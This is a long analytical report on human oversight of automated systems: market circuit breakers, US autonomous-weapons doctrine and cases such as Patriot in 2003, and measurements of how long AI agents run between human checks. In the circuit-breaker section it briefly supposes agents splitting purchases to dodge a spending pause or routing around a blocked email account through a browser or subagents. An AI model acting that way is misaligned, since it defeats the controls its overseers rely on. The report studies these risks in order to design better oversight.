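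Kirilenko and colleagues found that as prices fell, high-frequency traders, whose software trades the most and the fastest, traded much as they had on the three previous days. But they could not absorb an order as large as the algorithm's. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the algorithm had to sell.

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, while US shares trade on many. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

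In the share market, staff at some trading firms did have time to decide. According to the joint report, these firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the risks. Some firms then carried on, others traded less, and some withdrew altogether. Withdrawing was a reasonable way for a firm to protect itself, but so many firms did it that hardly any buyers remained.

Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. The rule that allowed this protected those sellers by giving people much more time to prevent lasting harm.

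### The halts now in force

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced price limits for individual shares. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how these "limit up-limit down" rules work. Software averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For a large company whose shares average $25, the band is 5% either way, or $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. If they do neither, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

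Because the average follows the price, these limits catch sudden moves but not steady ones. A share that loses 4% every five minutes would fall by almost 40% in an hour without triggering a pause. The market-wide halts do catch a steady fall across the whole market, because they are based on the fall from the previous day's close.

| Type of limit | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of large companies, and many exchange-traded funds | 5% from the five-minute average | 15 seconds at the limit, then a five-minute pause |
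| Most other shares and funds | 10% from the five-minute average | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Overnight trading, from 6 December 2026 | 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | Exchanges block trades beyond the limit, with no automatic pause |

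The single-share limits are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers* lists the same three percentages for stock index futures in 2025, so trading in shares and futures now stops together.

Individual shares reached their limits 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 of these cases led to a five-minute pause. The other 89% ended within 15 seconds, which is too short for anyone who wasn't already watching the share to react, so software probably resolved most of them. The number of pauses rose by 22% from 2024, but the committee saw no need to recalibrate the limits and made no substantive changes in 2025.

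The main change in 2026 is a set of price limits for overnight trading, which exchanges are about to start offering. The SEC approved the limits in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), and they apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. They are based on the closing price and the last standard-size trade before 7:45 p.m. If a share closed at $50 and that last trade was at $54, it could trade overnight between $40 and $64.80.

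Hitting an overnight limit does not trigger a pause, but the exchange that lists the share may call a halt, for example if orders keep arriving outside the limits. The halt lasts for the rest of the night, and trading resumes when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers.

### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower, and many on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, did especially badly. Late openings and pauses left traders without current prices for some of those shares, so they could not tell what the funds were worth. Some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

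In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days in a ten-day period, and all US exchanges stopped trading each time. The trading firm Optiver says in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that each halt has ten minutes without trading and a five-minute auction. Optiver thinks the exchanges coordinated exceptionally well during normal trading hours.

Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* mentions reports that hundreds of New York shares were slow to open after one halt, although the effect on funds seemed smaller than in 2015.

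The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) examined trading around the four halts and found that, on average, prices stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Chen, however, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Selling before the halt

Investors cannot sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so some want to hold fewer shares when it begins. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model this incentive mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, these investors sell, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy their shares. The fall brings the market closer to the threshold and prompts more selling. Traders call this the "magnet effect".

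Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came to a halt, which matches the model.

China's experience shows that a tight threshold can work badly. In January 2016, regulators introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The system triggered halts on two of its first four days. On the second of those days, prices reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. Regulators quickly abolished the system. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed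 the adjustment of prices to new information.

Chen advises setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves. Suppose a market's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%. It would fall to a 5% threshold at some point on about one day in 22, and to a 7% threshold on about one day in 200. If the standard deviation were 1%, it would almost never reach either. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a 5% threshold would still interrupt ordinary trading much more often in the more volatile market.

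Chen also thinks price alone is a poor trigger for halts, because a fall may be a sensible response to bad news. He wants regulators to look for more direct signs of disorderly trading.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) also makes a theoretical case for halts. It compares a market panic to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to do the same. A halt can interrupt such a run even if nobody learns anything new about the companies. But if prices are falling because of real news, the halt mostly delays the fall.

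The WFE, which represents the exchanges that operate such halts, found evidence against the magnet effect in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Chen and colleagues, because the WFE studied the final moments before four halts in the share market, while Chen and colleagues studied futures over seven years, at every distance from the threshold.

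Neither study can fully separate the effect of the halt from the effect of the crisis. A market gets close to a 7% fall only on very bad days, when prices would swing widely anyway. Prices also often steady after an extreme moment even without a halt, so the WFE's result and the five-second pause of 2010 make halts look more effective than they are. The four halts in 2020 all came from the same crisis, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

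A better test would compare similar shares that have different limits on the same day. US rules make this possible because a company just inside a major index has a 5% limit and one just outside it has a 10% limit. There would be stronger evidence of a magnet effect if shares with the 5% limit became more volatile as they approached it, while shares with the 10% limit did not become more volatile at the same price change.

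### How a halt changes the deadline

A trading halt, like a hold on payments, postpones the harm deadline but doesn't help anyone decide faster. Suppose a risk manager needs six minutes to work out why a share is falling, and the firm's losses become unacceptable after two minutes of trading. With a five-second pause, the manager is still almost four minutes late. A five-minute pause moves the deadline from two minutes to seven, leaving a minute to spare.

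This margin disappears if several shares pause together. If three do, and the manager investigates them one after another, she finishes the last one after 18 minutes. A halt designed for one share at a time may therefore give people too little time on a day like 24 August 2015.

Most of these halts end after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has understood the problem. The EU's automatic switch-off for trading algorithms instead lasts until a person restarts the algorithm, so a false alarm is more expensive if that person is asleep or on holiday.

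A halt also postpones only the harm that trading would cause. An investor who has to raise cash by three o'clock still has the same deadline but less time to sell, which is one reason people might sell before a halt.

### Could a circuit breaker work for AI agents?

Suppose a company's automated purchasing agent normally spends about €200 an hour, and software pauses it if it spends more than €1,000 in any hour. All its payments go through one account, and an order for office chairs can wait until morning without harming anyone. The agent does no further damage before a manager arrives. This arrangement closely resembles a market halt and could work well.

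Many agents produce no number as informative as a price. A customer service agent that gives wrong advice may send as many messages an hour as one that gives good advice. A company can count deleted files, failed logins or emails to new recipients. These counts would catch a runaway process like Knight's, but not an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person, because the harm is done in a single ordinary-looking action. Testers would also need to check whether an agent that can see its remaining budget splits or rushes its purchases to avoid a pause, much as traders may sell before a halt.

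Stopping may also be unsafe when an agent controls a building's ventilation or is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, whereas shares do not deteriorate during a trading halt. Engineers have to design a paused state for such agents in advance. For example, the ventilation could return to a fixed setting, and the database agent could finish or undo its current batch before stopping.

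An agent may also have several ways to act, so if a company blocks the agent's email account, the agent might continue through a web browser or through other agents it has given part of the work. The company can reduce this problem by routing every action through one gateway that can block them all. But the gateway covers only the company's own agents, whereas US price limits apply to 17 exchanges at once. If agents from many companies react to one another, pausing one company's agents could leave the rest running, much as shares kept falling when trading in the E-mini paused in 2010.

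The problem that triggered a market halt can resolve itself, because new buyers may arrive before the auction. A paused agent, however, usually restarts with the same instructions and the same corrupted record, so it is likely to repeat its mistake. For most agents, the pause should therefore last until someone has found and corrected the cause, rather than for a fixed time.

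## What does military doctrine ask of a human on the loop, and has it worked?

When a company pauses a faulty purchasing agent, the worst result is usually late deliveries, but if an air-defence crew pauses its system during a missile attack, people may die. Weapons are harder for humans to supervise than trading software because a supervisor can do harm by pausing the system as well as by letting it continue.

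Suppose a sea-skimming missile first appears on a warship's radar 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 30. If six of the faster missiles come at once and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take a minute, twice as long as the crew has. Militaries call this a saturation attack, meaning one that overwhelms a defence by numbers.

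### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules for such systems are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised under the same title in 2023.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon is malfunctioning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop.

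The words about unacceptable damage amount to a harm deadline. The operator's intervention latency must be shorter than the time the weapon needs to do that much damage. But the directive gives no figure for either time, and it requires realistic testing without specifically requiring anyone to time the operators. It also sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. According to Just Security, the defence company Anduril already advertises teams of drones under a single operator.

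A weapon can change category while its hardware stays the same. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. If a commander stopped requiring that decision, the drone would be an operator-supervised weapon instead of a semi-autonomous one.

The US directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the term vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander can therefore exercise that judgment before the weapon is active, when deciding where and when to use it.

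Even officials misdescribe this requirement. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, calls the requirement for a human in the loop a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive's text supports him, since it sets out how an autonomous weapon can be approved.

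The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and, since 2023, an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. The directive leaves the numbers to the people planning the mission, so the time limit could be five minutes or five days.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, area and other relevant constraints |
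| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Crewed bases and platforms, against time-critical or saturation attacks | The same, plus networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Targets allowed under that exemption | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself | No matching rule |
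| Correcting faults after fielding | No specific requirement on speed | Reviewers check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |

### Less review where there is less time

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks don't need this approval, although they still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The exemption therefore covers weapons whose operators have very little time to correct a mistake.

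There is a reasonable case for it, because a gun that fires only at objects moving fast towards its own ship has a narrow task, and few other things behave like an incoming missile. But restricting targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft also counts as equipment.

The 2023 addition is harder to justify. It exempts the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and, unlike the older exemption, does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Losing a robot costs money and may cause the mission to fail, but operators can wait longer when nobody is inside the vehicle they are protecting.

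Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. Without published reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon because its operators would have had too little time.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the Pentagon expects of supervisors.

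The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for "controllable" systems, which it defines as those whose operation and outcomes people can monitor and on which they can "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't mention time, so an operator who corrected a weapon after it had hit the wrong building might satisfy it, but would not meet the directive's stricter test of intervening before unacceptable damage.

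A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law.

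A Senate committee approved a draft that would go some way towards this. The draft would require human supervision, a means of intervening in or ending an engagement, and adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It contains no response times, but it would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually show how quickly operators notice a fault and how often they are too late. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds.

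*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons, do not always closely follow its guidelines.

### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented test of human supervision came before the directive, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries defended troops and bases against missiles. The Patriot system can recommend firing to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself unless the crew stops it.

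On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the crew. The crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

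The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had little reason to doubt that it was. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of other air traffic. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

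A person was in the loop in this case, and a minute is longer than many air-defence crews can expect. More time looking at the same screen would not have helped much, because everything on it supported the same wrong conclusion. Waiting would have helped because the aircraft was about to turn, which would have given the crew new evidence. A second source of information, such as a working link to other radars, might have helped more than another minute.

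The following day, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it, without killing anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Scharre reconstructs the 2 April shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire by itself. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed them. Because Patriot was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

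Standby was a sensible limit to set in advance, and it worked until someone lifted it. The officer's order to get ready then had the effect of an order to fire, which the officer had not intended. Even with a stop button, a supervisor in that position needs to know what the system will do next.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, which is strong evidence that automation was useful. But the board also found that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned "to trust the system's software". It noted that this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews faced nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

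Those numbers greatly affect how much a crew should trust an alert. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it raises about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alerts are for friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alert in 200 would have been false at the same error rate. The crews' habit of trusting the machine was right only for the war its designers had planned for.

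The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better ways to identify friendly aircraft and share information between units. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Crews also lose vigilance when they spend most of their time watching a screen where little happens, so Hawley wanted them to practise much harder situations than routine drills provide.

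### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Patriot crews had little time to decide because something seemed to be flying at them. Reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza describe very short reviews even though no incoming threat set the deadline.

Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with experience of the war. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One told Abraham he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the investigation, the army knew from a sample check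 that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account and said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the IDF's own rules.

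The public record is not enough to settle this. The officers are anonymous and may have seen only part of the process, while the IDF's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do but not how long they spend on it. Logs of when each analyst opened and approved a target would be far better evidence than either account.

The officer who spoke of being a stamp said he approved dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. These figures do not suggest that he lacked time for longer reviews, though he may have had other work, or an operation may have required many approvals at once.

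What the officer checked also mattered more than how long he took. If Lavender wrongly marked a man as a militant, confirming the target's sex could not reveal the mistake. At an error rate of 10%, sixty targets would include six people marked by mistake, and this check would catch only the women and perhaps the children among them. The records would show the same approval whether or not the officer had examined the intelligence.

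Defenders of fast approvals could argue that a target may stay in one place only briefly. That is a reason to decide quickly whether to strike at a given moment, but a much weaker reason to rush the decision about whether someone is a militant, which analysts can usually study before they know where the person will be.

These officers were in the loop by the usual definition, because no strike went ahead without approval. The case therefore falls outside the directive's category for operator-supervised weapons. It might fall outside a directive like the American one altogether, because that directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, however, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

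The same question has arisen over the US war with Iran in 2026. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each. Early in the war, the US also mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A reviewer who sees only the label will approve such a target however long the review takes. Showing when the label was last confirmed would at least let the reviewer question whether it is still accurate.

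### Is a few seconds of supervision still control?

People who favour automatic defence argue that if a missile arrives in 30 seconds, requiring approval for every shot could mean losing the ship. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any discussion of the US rules has to include what adversaries are doing, because the military will need to respond to their new capabilities.

They can also point out that people make terrible mistakes even with more time. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack. The US Navy's investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Human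 approval did not prevent the disaster, even though the system's data were more accurate than the crew's reports.

Critics reply that a supervisor with a few seconds can learn only what the machine has already displayed, and so adds little to safety but may still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in an article of the same name (2019), because the person absorbs responsibility for a system much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command". That is fair to a commander who chose where to switch the weapon on, but much less so to an operator who had ten seconds to overrule it.

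More broadly, Gallego told NOTUS that if AI takes people out of decisions to kill, killing and going to war both become easier. This concern applies more to attacks than to shooting down missiles, and it would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake.

Both sides can be right about the same weapon, because a ship may need to fire before anyone can approve the shot, and the officer watching the screen may have almost no chance of preventing the first mistake. The officer can still prevent later ones, which matters because, as Scharre argues, the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how long it runs. Suppose a faulty system fires at a friendly aircraft every five minutes and the officer needs two minutes to understand the fault and switch it off. The officer would be too late to save the first aircraft but would stop the system before it fired at a second.

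The officer can also decide when automatic mode is worth the risk. A crew might switch it on when intelligence warns of a large attack and return to approving each shot when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. A person can take minutes or hours over that decision, so it suits them much better than a veto they have only a few seconds to use. Because the veto provides little protection, letting the weapon fire by itself has to be justified by its error rate and the limits around it.

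### Moving the judgment earlier

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, proposes such limits in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
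- how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- the situations in which a military uses it, such as places without civilians.

It also calls for human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. The US directive overlaps with this list on time and area but does not ban either kind of weapon. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that targets people would need the senior officials' approval.

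*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three measures that militaries can combine: restricting the weapon, controlling the environment in which they use it, and having a person supervise it. If communications are too slow for real supervision, militaries must compensate with stricter limits on the weapon or the environment.

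Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues make a similar argument in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), treating control as something several people exercise over a long period. Prior control includes the instructions and limits that people set before a mission, and real-time control covers what they do during it. To cover both, a rating would have to look beyond the operator's last few seconds to the planning, and also consider whether anybody can respond when the plan no longer fits.

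Plans can quickly become outdated. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but it is unclear whether the scattered tanks are still the same group.

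A commander's decision to attack moving targets goes out of date quickly, because the area they could have reached grows with the square of the time elapsed. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 20 square kilometres. If the drones search everywhere the tanks could have gone, cutting the delay to a quarter cuts the search area to a sixteenth, and with it the number of other vehicles the drones might mistake for the tanks.

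A limit on the number of engagements does not depend on anyone reacting. Suppose a weapon can attack six targets an hour, and its operator loses contact for two hours just as a fault begins. It could make 12 wrongful attacks, but if its software allows only two attacks per mission, it can make at most two, however long the operator takes to intervene. Such limits are much easier to accept for attack than for defence, because a defensive system with the same limit would stop after the second incoming missile and let the third through.

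Limits on target type are only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise the target. In the loss of the Tornado, Patriot's software had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at those. A ban on automatic fire along the approach to a friendly airfield would not depend on recognition, but an enemy who learned of it could send missiles along the same route.

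### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts conducts the talks and has been drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

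The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In November of that year, the countries negotiating in Geneva extended their work on an instrument without agreeing that it would be legally binding. They can keep negotiating limits on targets, duration and area, but no country has yet accepted a new obligation to apply them.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a treaty because a government can rewrite its own policy at any time. The 90-day order to revise the US directive is an example. Governments that prefer non-binding rules argue that existing law already covers these weapons and that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obey it.

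Disagreement over terms has also slowed the talks. Even close allies describe the human role differently. Australia's coalition partners use three formulations, according to The Cove, a professional development website of the Australian Army. Countries will probably struggle to write common rules while they mean different things by the same words, according to Just Security.

Measurable limits might reduce that problem. Governments that disagree about what "meaningful" or "appropriate" control means could still agree that a certain type of weapon must switch itself off after 30 minutes or stay within a given area. Checking compliance would be difficult, since a military can change these settings in software and has good reasons to keep them secret. The limits would also have to differ between a ship's missile defence and a drone searching for tanks, so negotiators would need to agree on categories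 of weapon before setting limits for each.

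## How long do AI agents run between human checks?

A military planner can set a maximum running time for a weapon before a mission, but many users of AI agents set no such limit. An agent's running time therefore depends on the task, the software's settings and how often the user steps in. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and mainly cover Claude Code. Other large developers do not appear to have published comparable figures.

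### From 45 seconds to 45 minutes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long Claude Code works in each "turn". A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

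The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic's possible explanations for the fall are that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned to more narrowly defined work after holiday hobby projects.

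One turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes, as long as 60 median turns. A company whose developers start 5,000 turns a day could expect about five of them to be this long, and a rating based on the median would not reflect them.

The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models are not the only cause, and that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. This is plausible, but if users switched to each new model gradually, that would also have smoothed out any jumps.

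An agent's unsupervised time can be shorter or longer than a turn. It is shorter if the user watches the screen while the agent works, and longer if the user types "continue" without reading anything when the turn ends. Three unwatched 20-minute turns joined by two such prompts leave the agent unsupervised for an hour.

### Shorter turns, same number of actions

Turns can also become shorter without oversight improving. Suppose a coding job takes 80 actions and nobody checks the work until the end. The agent can finish sooner if it uses a faster model or divides the job among subagents (helper agents that work at the same time).

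| Set-up | Turn duration | Actions per minute | Actions in the first five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| One agent, 2.5 times as fast | 16 minutes | 5 | 25 |
| Four subagents at the original speed | 10 minutes | 8 | 40 |
| Four subagents, 2.5 times as fast | 4 minutes | 20 | All 80 |

The user has 80 actions to check in every case. But if the agent makes a mistake at the start and the user takes five minutes to notice and stop it, the slowest set-up will have taken ten actions and the fastest will have finished the job. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast for one of its models, though real jobs would speed up less because agents also wait for tests and other programs.

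Turn duration is even less useful for agents that start work by themselves. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Suppose such an agent works for 40 seconds every 15 minutes, and nobody checks it from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. It runs for 64 hours without a check, but each of its roughly 256 turns is shorter than Claude Code's median turn.

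Counting actions avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Many actions change nothing, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes while trying to get information from a colleague in a simulated company. Only two changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong. It renamed a user account and sent a message to the wrong person. For most of the run, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer could have missed the two consequential decisions among the other 96 actions.

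### A person involved in 73% of tool calls

Anthropic's February study also examined almost a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

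The 73% is a poor measure of how many actions a person could have stopped, partly because "involved in some way" is a weak condition. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a customer's message that the agent is only moderating. But some companies may also have people review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

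A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic cannot reliably join API calls into sessions, so it cannot tell how many calls an agent makes between checks. That number matters because small risks per action add up. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and occurred at random, a chain of ten actions would have an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a chain of 100 would have a 55% chance. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain products, though, which would leave many chains with none and some with several.

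The two percentages also do not show how often irreversible actions happen without human involvement. The 0.8% could fall entirely within the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement, or entirely outside it. A regulator would need to know how much the two groups overlap.

### Running time and task difficulty

People sometimes compare turn durations with time horizons, which measure task difficulty in human working time. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a later estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

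An agent might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, or spend 20 minutes waiting for a slow test that takes a person no effort. METR's tests also have no user who interrupts and no real consequences for failure.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, but argues that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is poor evidence for this, since an agent could use all of its ability and still finish in 42 minutes. Even if Anthropic is right, someone needs to check the work of an agent that fails at half of its hardest tasks to find out which ones it failed.

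### Ten steps in most deployed systems

Other companies' agents seem to run for much shorter stretches than Claude Code's longest turns. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot projects. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

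Only 60 of the 86 developers answered this question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Pan and colleagues recruited the developers through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also predates the agents of 2026.

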